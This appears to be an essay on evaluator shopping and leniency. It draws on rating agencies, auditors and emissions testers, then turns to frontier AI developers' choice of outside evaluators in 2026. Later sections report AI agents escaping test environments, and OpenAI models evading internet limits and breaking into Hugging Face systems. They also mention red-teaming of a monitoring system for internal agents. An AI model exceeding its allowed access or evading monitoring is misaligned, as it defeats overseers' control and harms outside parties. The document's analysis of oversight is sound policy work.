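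In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010, later published in the Journal of Finance), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro show how much damage a group of uncritical readers can do. In their model, an issuer wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments never default, and bad ones sometimes do. A rating agency sets its fee, receives an imperfect private signal about the investment and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so it never pays for a bad one. Some investors are "trusting" and take ratings at face value. The others, who are "sophisticated", understand the agency's incentives but cannot see its signal. If the investment defaults, everyone discovers whether the agency lied. If it did, investors ignore its ratings from then on.

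The agency rates everything as good whenever its fee exceeds the loss it expects from damage to its reputation, which is another form of the leniency condition. When more investors are trusting, an inflated rating is worth more to the issuer and the agency can charge more for it. Inflation is therefore most likely in a boom, when investors are more trusting and defaults are rare. Bolton and colleagues also find that an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for large or repeat issuers.

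The market still fails when investors are sophisticated. Once they know that the agency rates everything as good, they learn nothing from its ratings and won't buy at the high price. An issuer with a good investment then has no way to prove it. The AI equivalent would be a careful developer whose favourable report looks just like everyone else's.

Investors who trust ratings may have little reason to question them. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these investors may be fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the investment performs, or whose rules allow them to buy only highly rated products. A purchasing officer whose checklist asks for an outside evaluation of an AI model has about as little reason to question the evaluator's standards.

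### Exposure comes rarely or late

A weak evaluation of a public AI product may be exposed quickly. Anyone with an account can attack the safeguards, and an evaluator will look careless if it vouched for protections that a hobbyist breaks within a week. This is a strong objection for safeguard tests, and fear of embarrassment may be enough to keep evaluators of public products reasonably honest.

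It is much weaker when the evaluator examines things that outsiders cannot see, such as internal models, security or how a company makes release decisions. Even a public failure does not prove leniency, because the evaluator can say that its tests were imperfect or that the developer has since updated the model. Bolton and colleagues assume that a default always reveals whether the rating agency lied, and they call this assumption "somewhat extreme". Real rating agencies can also blame honest error.

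Deterrence is weakest for catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of the Illinois law. An unsafe model may go for years without causing a disaster. Suppose that only a disaster would expose the evaluator, and that the chance of one is 1 in 100. The evaluator's potential loss would then have to exceed $1 billion to outweigh the $10 million gain in the earlier example. Few evaluators are worth that much, and once a disaster would cost an evaluator everything it has, a worse one adds no further deterrence.

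Delay further weakens the threat of lawsuits. Moore and colleagues note that an auditor who confronts a client loses income and status immediately, while the penalty for not doing so may come years later or never. People who must choose between a certain loss and a gamble on a larger one tend to gamble. Legislators can also reduce the threat, as they did for American accounting firms in 1995 with a law that the industry had supported.

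### Bias without intent

An evaluator may also be lenient without knowing it. Moore and colleagues think deliberate corruption is the exception. They call the usual process "moral seduction", in which pressures build up gradually until professionals slant their conclusions while believing they are being fair.

Selective attention is part of the reason. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more harshly. They are also more willing to approve someone else's self-serving proposal than to make one themselves, and approving proposals is most of what auditors do. An evaluator reviewing a developer's own safety claims is in the same position as an auditor, whereas one running its own capability test has to produce the result itself.

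Small concessions can also grow. Moore and colleagues hypothesize about how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. In their account, an auditor lets through a practice at the edge of the rules one year. The next year, the auditor overlooks something just outside the rules to justify the first decision. In the third year, the auditor endorses a clear violation because that is easier than admitting the earlier mistakes. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are hiding the violation together.

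Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea on 139 professional auditors. Each read five accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor thinking of buying into it. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%. The gap is modest, and the cases were hypothetical. But the roles were assigned by only a line of text, with no real client or fee, and the auditors had reason to be on their guard. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen after its collapse, and their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias". Asking the auditors to work out their own figures before judging the company's should have helped if approving other people's proposals were a large part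 of the problem, but it made no significant difference.

In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a company. After advising their side, the agents privately estimated the company's value and could earn extra money if they came close to a neutral expert panel's estimate. The agents' private estimates still favoured their own side, which suggests that the agents believed them.

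Heavier penalties will have little effect on unconscious bias, because someone who sincerely thinks a report is fair does not weigh the chance of exposure against the loss. Investigators who look for an incriminating email may find nothing, because nobody intended to bias the report. This kind of bias also needs room for judgement, and frontier AI evaluation leaves plenty. Moore and colleagues add that people reason more self-critically when they must answer to a respected audience whose views they cannot easily guess. An evaluator reporting to a developer knows which findings the developer hopes for, so it has less reason to be self-critical.

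### What competition does

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, adding a second rating agency can make the market work less well, although economists usually expect competition to improve a service. An issuer needs only one good rating to win over trusting investors, and a second agency gives it another chance to get one. This makes two truthful agencies worse for the market than one truthful agency. Two truthful agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings, so competition would help if it stopped agencies from inflating. But in a simple two-period version of the model, agencies inflate under the same conditions whether there is one agency or two.

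Bolton and colleagues would make issuers pay for a rating before seeing it, and would require every paid rating to be published. They warn that an agency paid regardless of its findings may stop investing in accurate methods, so someone would also have to oversee those methods.

Their main model takes the quality of each agency's information as given, but that is where supporters of licensed competition in AI oversight expect the greatest gains. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) develops Hadfield's scheme of compulsory oversight by licensed private regulators. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack technical skill, while industry has it but was not elected to decide how much risk the public should bear. They want the scheme to solve both problems by having governments set the required outcomes and licensees choose the methods. A private regulator of banks, for instance,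 might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and audits its AI systems. They doubt that the public sector would build such tools. Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.

The proposal relies on government licensing, not competition, to keep standards up. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), states that each private regulator must show that it meets the government's required outcomes to keep its licence, so regulators compete on things such as price and technique rather than on how well they achieve public goals.

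In the leniency condition, a licence raises both *R* and *p*. An evaluator with six $20 million clients would lose all $120 million if it lost its licence, whatever its clients thought of it. Government checks would also expose leniency without a disaster having to happen first. With the earlier figures, leniency would become unprofitable once the checks caught more than about 8% of cases.

Weil doubts that governments could check the evaluators' work. A public body would need technical expertise and the independence to resist powerful companies, and a government that had such a body would have much less reason to outsource evaluations. The objection is serious, but it is overstated because rechecking a sample of evaluations takes fewer people than conducting all of them.

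Measuring outcomes is the harder problem. Hadfield and Clark's examples include fraudulent transactions and self-driving car accidents, which happen often enough for a government to count. Catastrophes, such as a pandemic that a client's model helped to cause, are too rare to grade an evaluator by. The government would have to judge the quality of the evaluator's work directly, which again takes expertise. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance.

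Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could submit to a private body that the government authorises and oversees, and in return be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The government could authorise as many bodies as it wanted. Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows the best approach to governing AI, so several bodies should compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Having several bodies is an advantage over a single evaluator, whose blind spots would affect every developer at once. Ball recognises the risk of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it.

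The legal protection gives the government something to bargain with, since developers may accept demanding standards in exchange for fewer lawsuits. But it also makes a pass more valuable, which gives developers more reason to seek out a lenient body. Weil adds that a developer with such protection no longer has a reason to reduce risk in every cost-effective way, only in the ways that earn the protection.

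Competition can also lower standards among the organisations that train and certify evaluators. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, warn that rival certifiers may cut quality to offer cheaper and faster credentials, and they want policymakers to set minimum requirements. Such requirements keep out incompetent evaluators but not competent ones that are lenient with their clients.

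To stop evaluators from bending their findings, a government must be willing to take licences away, which is harder when few evaluators hold one. Connecticut's pilot allows at most five evaluators. If two lost their approval, the other three would have to take on their clients, and officials might hesitate to remove a third even with good evidence against it.

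## Shopping for inspectors in finance, car testing and medical devices

Bond issuers, public companies, car owners and makers of medical devices all choose their own inspectors and usually pay them. Researchers have records from these markets of a kind that nobody yet has for AI, including thousands of credit ratings to compare with later defaults and millions of car tests.

The records also help to distinguish shopping by clients from catering by inspectors, since a single favourable report could result from either. If clients shop among honest inspectors, a client with two favourable verdicts should be less risky than a client with one, because some of those with one will have hidden a bad verdict. If inspectors cater, they should depart from their own methods in the client's favour, especially when a rival is ready to take the work. Nearly all of this evidence comes from observing markets,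 and few researchers have been able to assign inspectors at random, as economists did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### Clients who chose the kinder verdict

An unfavourable audit opinion, such as a warning that a company may not survive the year, can scare off lenders and investors. Comparing a company's opinions before and after it changes auditors reveals little about shopping, because the company's finances may also be getting worse. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, instead used records of British companies to model how likely each one was to receive an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it switched.

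Suppose a model estimates that a company has a 30% chance of an unfavourable audit opinion if it keeps its auditor and an 18% chance if it switches. One such company switching doesn't prove that it was shopping for a better opinion, but if companies in general choose the option with the lower chance, they are probably shopping. Lennox found that British companies did so, and that they would have received unfavourable opinions more often had they made the opposite decisions about switching. This method also detects companies that shop by keeping a lenient auditor, which a count of auditor changes would miss.

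Lennox then applied the method to American companies that dismissed their auditors between 1996 and 1998. In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002), he estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than the others, when a company could better predict what its auditor would conclude. The estimate is consistent with the view of Powers, the SEC lawyer, who had no figure but thought that most auditor changes in the 1980s had ordinary commercial reasons.

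The main weakness is that the avoided opinion is a statistical prediction. Published accounts omit much of what a company and its auditor know about each other, and the prediction cannot show which auditor was right. A company might escape an unfavourable opinion by leaving an auditor that was too harsh. Companies also seem to shop more when investors are optimistic. The American Accounting Association's *Investor Sentiment and Audit Opinion Shopping* summarises research that found this pattern when companies sought favourable opinions on their internal financial controls, much as Bolton and colleagues' theory of credit ratings would predict.

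Shopping for credit ratings is easiest with structured securities. To create them, a bank pools mortgages or other loans and sells claims, called tranches, on the repayments. Owners of the senior tranches collect first, so even a pool of risky loans can produce tranches with the top rating, AAA. Many of the worst failures of 2007 and 2008 were collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of bonds, loans or tranches of earlier deals.

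Before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms in 2010, a bank that disliked an agency's rating of a CDO could pay a small contract-breaking fee to keep it hidden (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013, *Rating Shopping or Catering?*). Eric Kolchinsky, a former team director at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

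Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, looked for evidence of ratings shopping in 30,499 tranches that served as collateral for 534 CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007. If issuers shopped, a tranche with only one rating might be one that other agencies had viewed less favorably. Among securities of the same type and year, a tranche with one rating was about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than a tranche with three. The raw figures, which mix different kinds of security, show the opposite pattern. By January 2008, the agencies had downgraded 13% of tranches with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three.

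Tranches that only S&P had rated did worst. Industry analysts had already criticised one of S&P's models as lenient because it assumed that defaults by companies in different industries were unrelated. After S&P revised its criteria in December 2005, it put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list, 14 of which only S&P had rated.

The evidence is quite limited because Benmelech and Dlugosz could not see which ratings issuers had requested but not published, and because more than 80% of their tranches had at least two ratings. They concluded that shopping probably played some part in the collapse but did not clearly cause it.

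Griffin and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in the CDOs themselves. They checked which of 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 had suffered an "event of default", a formal breach of the deal's terms. The odds of a breach were about a third as high for CDOs rated by Moody's or S&P alone as for those rated by both. Investors had expected the reverse, and demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on AAA tranches with only one of the two ratings.

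The studies' results differ partly because they cover different securities over different periods. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the securities inside CDOs, and their data stop before the worst of the downgrades. Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs themselves into 2010, but only 11% of the deals were rated by just one of the two big agencies, and those may have been unusual in other ways. On balance, their result is hard to reconcile with pure shopping among honest agencies, because if a second AAA rating had been a real hurdle, the deals that cleared it should have been safer.

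Car owners also shop for inspectors. New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions, and drivers choose where to go. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Garages with more rivals nearby were also more likely to lose the customers they failed. Drivers can therefore end up at lenient garages without knowing in advance which ones are lenient, and AI developers could end up with lenient evaluators in the same way.

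Makers of medical devices in the European Union can shop for inspectors across borders. The maker of a higher-risk device pays a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices, and a certificate from any one of these bodies lets the maker sell the device throughout the EU. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of an artificial hip that did not exist. Its paperwork described problems like those of a metal implant that had already been withdrawn from sale. The journalists approached notified bodies in several countries and found one prepared to approve it. They were looking for lenient bodies, so their investigation does not show how common such bodies were, but a manufacturer with a defective implant would also look for them and would need only one.

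### Inspectors who bent their own methods

The clearest evidence of catering comes from comparing inspectors' verdicts with the results of their own methods. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) makes this comparison for 916 CDOs and one of the three big rating agencies. The agency's model calculated that, on average, 63.4% of a deal could safely carry an AAA rating, but the agency gave AAA to 75.5%.

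The agency raised the AAA share above the model's result in 84% of cases, and the increases were largest where the model's result was lowest. In the fifth of deals with the lowest results, the model gave an AAA share of 43% and the agency allowed 69%. As a result, very different deals ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

An agency may have good reasons to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal. But Griffin and Tang found that the factors rating agencies say they consider explained almost none of the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments were also more likely to be downgraded by July 2009, which suggests that the adjustments did not reflect greater safety. Griffin and Tang estimated that the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB, eight steps lower, if the agency had followed its model and its published default standards.

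They could not observe the agency's motives and acknowledged that a factor missing from their data might explain the adjustments. With data from only one agency, they also could not tell whether it was responding to a competitor. Griffin and colleagues later addressed this with data on 716 CDOs, including the inputs used by both Moody's and S&P.

The two agencies often disagreed about the same deal. Their estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 57%. Yet in the wider sample, among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave an AAA rating to 96% by value.

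The stricter agency moved towards the more lenient one. When Moody's model supported an AAA share 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P set its own share about 7% above its model's result. In the reverse case, Moody's went 3.5% above its model's result. A banker could encourage this by telling one agency selected details of the other's preliminary view.

For the deals whose collateral S&P had originally judged riskier, its later downgrades were more severe than Moody's. Its first assessment had contained useful information, which S&P set aside when it issued the rating. This counts against the possibility that S&P was simply learning from Moody's estimate. Griffin and colleagues call their regressions approximations and point out that catering depends on shopping, because an agency has no reason to give in to a client who can't go elsewhere.

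Witt (2010), a former Moody's manager, offered a more innocent explanation. He testified that Moody's, like almost every major participant in the markets, had failed to grasp the size of the housing bubble, and that people blamed the agencies far more than their mistakes justified. This misjudgment may well explain why so many AAA securities failed at once, but not why failures were worse where the agencies had strayed furthest from their models. Griffin and colleagues also quote Witt as saying that banks were "more than willing" to threaten to drop an agency from a deal.

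Catering can also happen where shopping is nearly impossible. S&P and Moody's rate almost every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer cannot suppress a bad rating. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this market to study the rise of a third agency, Fitch. In 1997, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry, and by 2007 it issued about a third. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could examine how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed where competition increased most.

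Those ratings became more generous. A 14-percentage-point rise in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch upgrade, such as from A-minus to A, for roughly one company in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time. The effect was strongest for heavily indebted companies, which care most about their ratings. Ratings also became less informative. In one estimate, where Fitch's share was small, companies with low, "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with higher, "investment-grade" ratings. Where Fitch's share was large, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

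Fitch did not choose its industries at random. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it grew faster in booming industries, and they got similar results using growth predicted from Fitch's 1995 market share. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), a re-examination, reports no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels after allowing for hidden differences between industries. The evidence for catering is therefore stronger for CDOs than for corporate bonds.

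Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million New York emissions tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages compete partly through the result. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to one extra pass for every 100 cars that should have failed. Controlling for the neighbourhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage raised the estimate to about 0.09 points.

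Bennett and colleagues had no direct observations of mechanics cheating, so they inferred leniency from pass rates, looking for patterns that honest testing would not produce. Nearby rivals did not increase leniency at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or university, and so had no customers to lose. Rivals had a larger effect on cars built before 2001, which are easier to pass fraudulently. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, and the rules allow older cars to have more of their self-checks incomplete afterwards. New garages responded more strongly to competition than established ones, perhaps because they had few regular customers and could not attract any by cutting the price.

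Each rival garage has only a small effect compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Much of that leniency probably doesn't depend on nearby rivals, since drivers can travel further and garages also want their repair business.

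### A certificate for a product the inspector never tested

The best-known failure of European device certification involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants that paid TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to certify its quality system. In 2010, French health inspectors investigating reports of ruptured implants found that PIP had been filling most of its implants with cheap, undeclared industrial silicone. Around 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013. The case was not a clear example of either shopping or catering.

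TÜV Rheinland had inspected PIP for more than a decade. It examined documents and procedures but did not test the implants, and it announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the undeclared silicone. No evidence has emerged that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland for its leniency or that TÜV Rheinland knew of the fraud. The fees may have affected the inspections indirectly, because an inspector that depends on its clients for income has little reason to do more than the rules require.

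The courts disagreed about how much the rules required. In a case brought by a German patient, the EU's highest court held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a company's business records, although they had to act if evidence suggested a problem. Checking PIP's invoices would have helped, since the company had bought far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. EU rules adopted in 2017 now require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

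### Where inspectors held firm

The agencies that failed on CDOs rated ordinary corporate bonds much better, although issuers paid them in both markets. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that in the recession of 2001 and 2002 the agencies downgraded 30% of corporate bonds, by an average of 1.8 notches. Downgrades of structured securities averaged 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. The collapse in house prices explains some of this difference, but the corporate market also has protections that the CDO market lacked. Public companies publish their accounts, so anyone can check a rating against them, and an issuer cannot withhold the information an agency needs or prevent it from publishing a rating.

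Concern for reputation seems to have restrained credit rating agencies for a time. Becker and Milbourn cite Covitz and Harrison's study of ratings from 1997 to 2002, which found that this concern outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P. Fitch was still small in most industries then. Becker and Milbourn argue, much as DeAngelo does about auditors, that competition weakens this restraint by shrinking the future profits an agency would lose along with its reputation. They conclude that reputation works best with a modest amount of competition.

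More competition sometimes improves inspectors' work. Becker and Milbourn point to research finding that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after S&P began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best. Competition also improved the work of stock analysts. Investors pay analysts indirectly, and their short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas a company's bond may not mature for ten or twenty years.

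*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government credit ratings from 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller and relatively lenient agency, gained share. It also reports that tighter regulation weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

But supervision has limits. New York officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of emissions garages in 2010, and the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 that year. Bennett and colleagues still found, in data from the same period, that nearby rivals made garages more lenient. They found little such effect for luxury cars, whose owners were much less likely to change garages, so customer loyalty seems to have kept garages honest where the threat of losing a licence did not always do so.

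### What carries over to AI evaluation

Frontier AI evaluation resembles the CDO market more than the others, mainly because clients are few and can keep results private.

| Market | Clients | Can a client escape an unwelcome result? | How mistakes come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | Thousands of companies | Rarely; S&P and Moody's publish ratings anyway | Defaults, often years later |
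| CDOs before 2010 | Investment banks with repeat business | Yes, for a small fee | Many defaults at once, in a crisis |
| New York emissions tests | Millions of drivers | Often, by retesting elsewhere | Undercover checks and unusual pass rates |
| EU medical devices in 2012 | Device makers | Often, by applying elsewhere | Injuries, journalists, government inspections |
| Frontier AI evaluation in 2026 | A handful of developers | Usually, if the contract restricts publication | Outside testers for public products; perhaps nothing for internal ones |

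Large clients appear to get better treatment when their products are hard to judge. Griffin and colleagues cite research on mortgage securities in which larger issuers received more favourable ratings and their securities later performed worse. Investors had demanded higher interest on those securities, which suggests they did not fully trust the ratings. A hospital or insurer that reads a favourable AI evaluation has no market price to check it against.

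Griffin and Tang report that the rating agencies gave CDO bankers free access to their rating software, so the bankers could redesign a deal until it scored well before asking for a rating. An AI developer can likewise test its model on public benchmarks, or on its own version of an evaluator's usual test, before choosing an evaluator. This makes shopping easier and lets the developer adapt its model to the test.

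AI evaluation has few settled standards compared with the other markets. A car's computer either reports a fault or doesn't, and accountants work from a long rulebook. These standards did not prevent cheating, but they gave researchers a baseline for detecting it. Griffin and Tang could detect lenient ratings because the rating agency had a model and departed from it. An AI evaluator that has never said what result would count as dangerous can be lenient without departing from any stated standard.

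AI evaluation also has too few transactions for the same statistical methods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 93% to 93.07% at the usual level of significance, researchers need about two million tests with the extra rival and two million without. Leniency among AI evaluators might be much greater and so easier to detect. But if lenient evaluators passed 90% of models and strict ones passed 70% of comparable models, researchers would still need about 60 reports from each group. If six developers each had an evaluation twice a year, as the FRONTIER Act would require of the largest developers, collecting those reports would take ten years, and the last models would hardly be comparable with the first.

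## How frontier AI companies chose their evaluators in 2026

There are too few evaluations of frontier AI for statistical analysis, so the best evidence of how developers choose evaluators is the terms of individual deals. Many of those terms became public in 2026. A series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments had made outside scrutiny a political issue, and journalists began asking who the evaluators were and who had hired them.

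### A small field in a hurry

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Seven of them are part of the year's main deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Four are nonprofits: METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what models can do unaided; Redwood Research, which studies how people might lose control of AI systems; SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology; and Transluce, which examines models and the tests that companies run on them. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers. Goodfire sells tools for studying what happens inside a model, and Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture.

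Third-party evaluators often have very little time. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test OpenAI's Astra model before release. SecureBio cut back its plans, then received only four days. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of "minimum operating conditions" from the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group. Evaluators who adopt AEF-1 answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. The standard's guidance is that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

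SecureBio could test for only four days, 16 fewer than AEF-1's guidance, and still follow the standard's disclosure rules. In practice, then, the standard does more to inform readers than to restrain developers. The disclosure is still useful because readers can discount a result when they know the test was that short.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside groups often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said AI companies "have all the bargaining power". But short deadlines are weak evidence of evaluator shopping, because a developer racing a rival to market has the same reason to hurry a strict evaluator as a lenient one.

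### Evaluators move inside the companies

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of the public product could not have revealed how OpenAI supervised its unreleased models. In September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

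In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that embedded evaluators have access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of an employee doing similar risk work, usually in the developer's offices. The developer should grant any further request unless it can give a specific reason to refuse. Evaluators should work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The developer should have only a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and evaluators should tell readers if a removal affects the conclusions.

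Embedding makes one form of shopping harder, because a company cannot as easily steer an evaluator towards its best-behaved system when the evaluator can see the others. But it does little about the choice of evaluator. The seven design questions in Charnock and colleagues' paper range from how long an assessment should last to how to handle serious concerns. They do not include who should pick the evaluator, though the paper lists evaluator independence among the terms a contract should cover.

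Embedding can also make evaluators more dependent on a client, because those who work among its staff every day have more to lose if it withdraws the invitation. Anthropic has compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, and has acknowledged that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that regulators send examiners to banks, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators.

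Two early trials were short. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood went to OpenAI to study what the agents had done. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, but the work took six days over three visits. The researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

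### Anthropic and Accenture

The most disputed appointment of the year went to Accenture, which already had a large commercial stake in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, the two companies formed a business group to help corporate customers adopt Claude. Accenture agreed to train 30,000 consultants on Claude, and it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). In March 2026, Accenture launched Cyber.AI, a security product that runs on Claude. It also projected that its work with AI partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir would more than double within a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

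On 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work. Faculty's staff would try to make the models misbehave, assess whether they act as their developers intend, and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of work. This figure does not represent a fee to Accenture.

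According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic also said that it would pay for Accenture's work directly, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or ...". Neither company's press release mentioned their existing business together. When NPR asked about the conflict of interest, Accenture pointed to the press releases and Anthropic did not respond.

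More than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter the same day asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The letter set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture has no evident problem with ownership, and nothing announced so far ties its pay to its findings. But it does have other significant business with Anthropic. It has similar business with OpenAI, so having it evaluate OpenAI instead would not remove the conflict.

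The commercial alliance matters more than the evaluation fee. Any evaluator that upsets its client risks losing a contract, but Accenture also earns money by installing Claude for other companies, so publishing a damaging report on Claude could hurt its own sales. In the leniency condition, this raises *V*, the value of the relationship that a harsh report would endanger.

DeAngelo's theory gives some reason for optimism. Accenture has many other clients and a famous name, so it has more to lose from a scandal than a small nonprofit does. But this discourages lenient evaluations only if those clients would leave over one. Most of them hire Accenture for consulting, and a bank that wants a new payroll system may not care much whether Accenture was too lenient with an AI developer.

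Anthropic had legitimate reasons to choose a firm like Accenture. It cited Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which few research nonprofits can match, and a large firm can hire and train evaluators faster than a small one. The deal is also non-exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*, Anthropic planned to add other evaluators, and Accenture planned to work with other developers. None of this proves that Anthropic expected Accenture to be lenient, but it does give outsiders good reason to want a second opinion on a favourable report from Accenture.

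### METR, which takes no fee

METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, and donations pay for its work. It seems much more independent than Accenture by this measure. But critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

METR has disclosed several ties to AI companies. It receives access to unreleased models and free use of AI products, which it acknowledges "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Some people on the project it was reporting on had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias".

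Refusing company money does not address the complaint about friendships. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, a single line of text naming the auditors' client biased their judgement, and a shared office is a stronger tie. Robin Bloomfield, a British specialist in the safety of complex systems who worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the industry during their careers. Excluding everyone with such ties might rule out most of the people able to do the work.

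METR's published findings are better evidence of its independence than its funding is. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The review criticized the argument without finding that the risk was high. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of the review, one of the report as first received and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and recommended that readers use the original. Publishing the original prevented Anthropic from quietly fixing the report and leaving the impression that METR had been satisfied all along.

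METR was critical again in November, after about 11 weeks of analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and found that the company's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The finding came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which had published the report in August, a few weeks before Amodei called for the industry to slow down and two months before the company filed to sell shares to the public. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions and conceded that the redactions made METR's work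 harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October, and one said that Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October.

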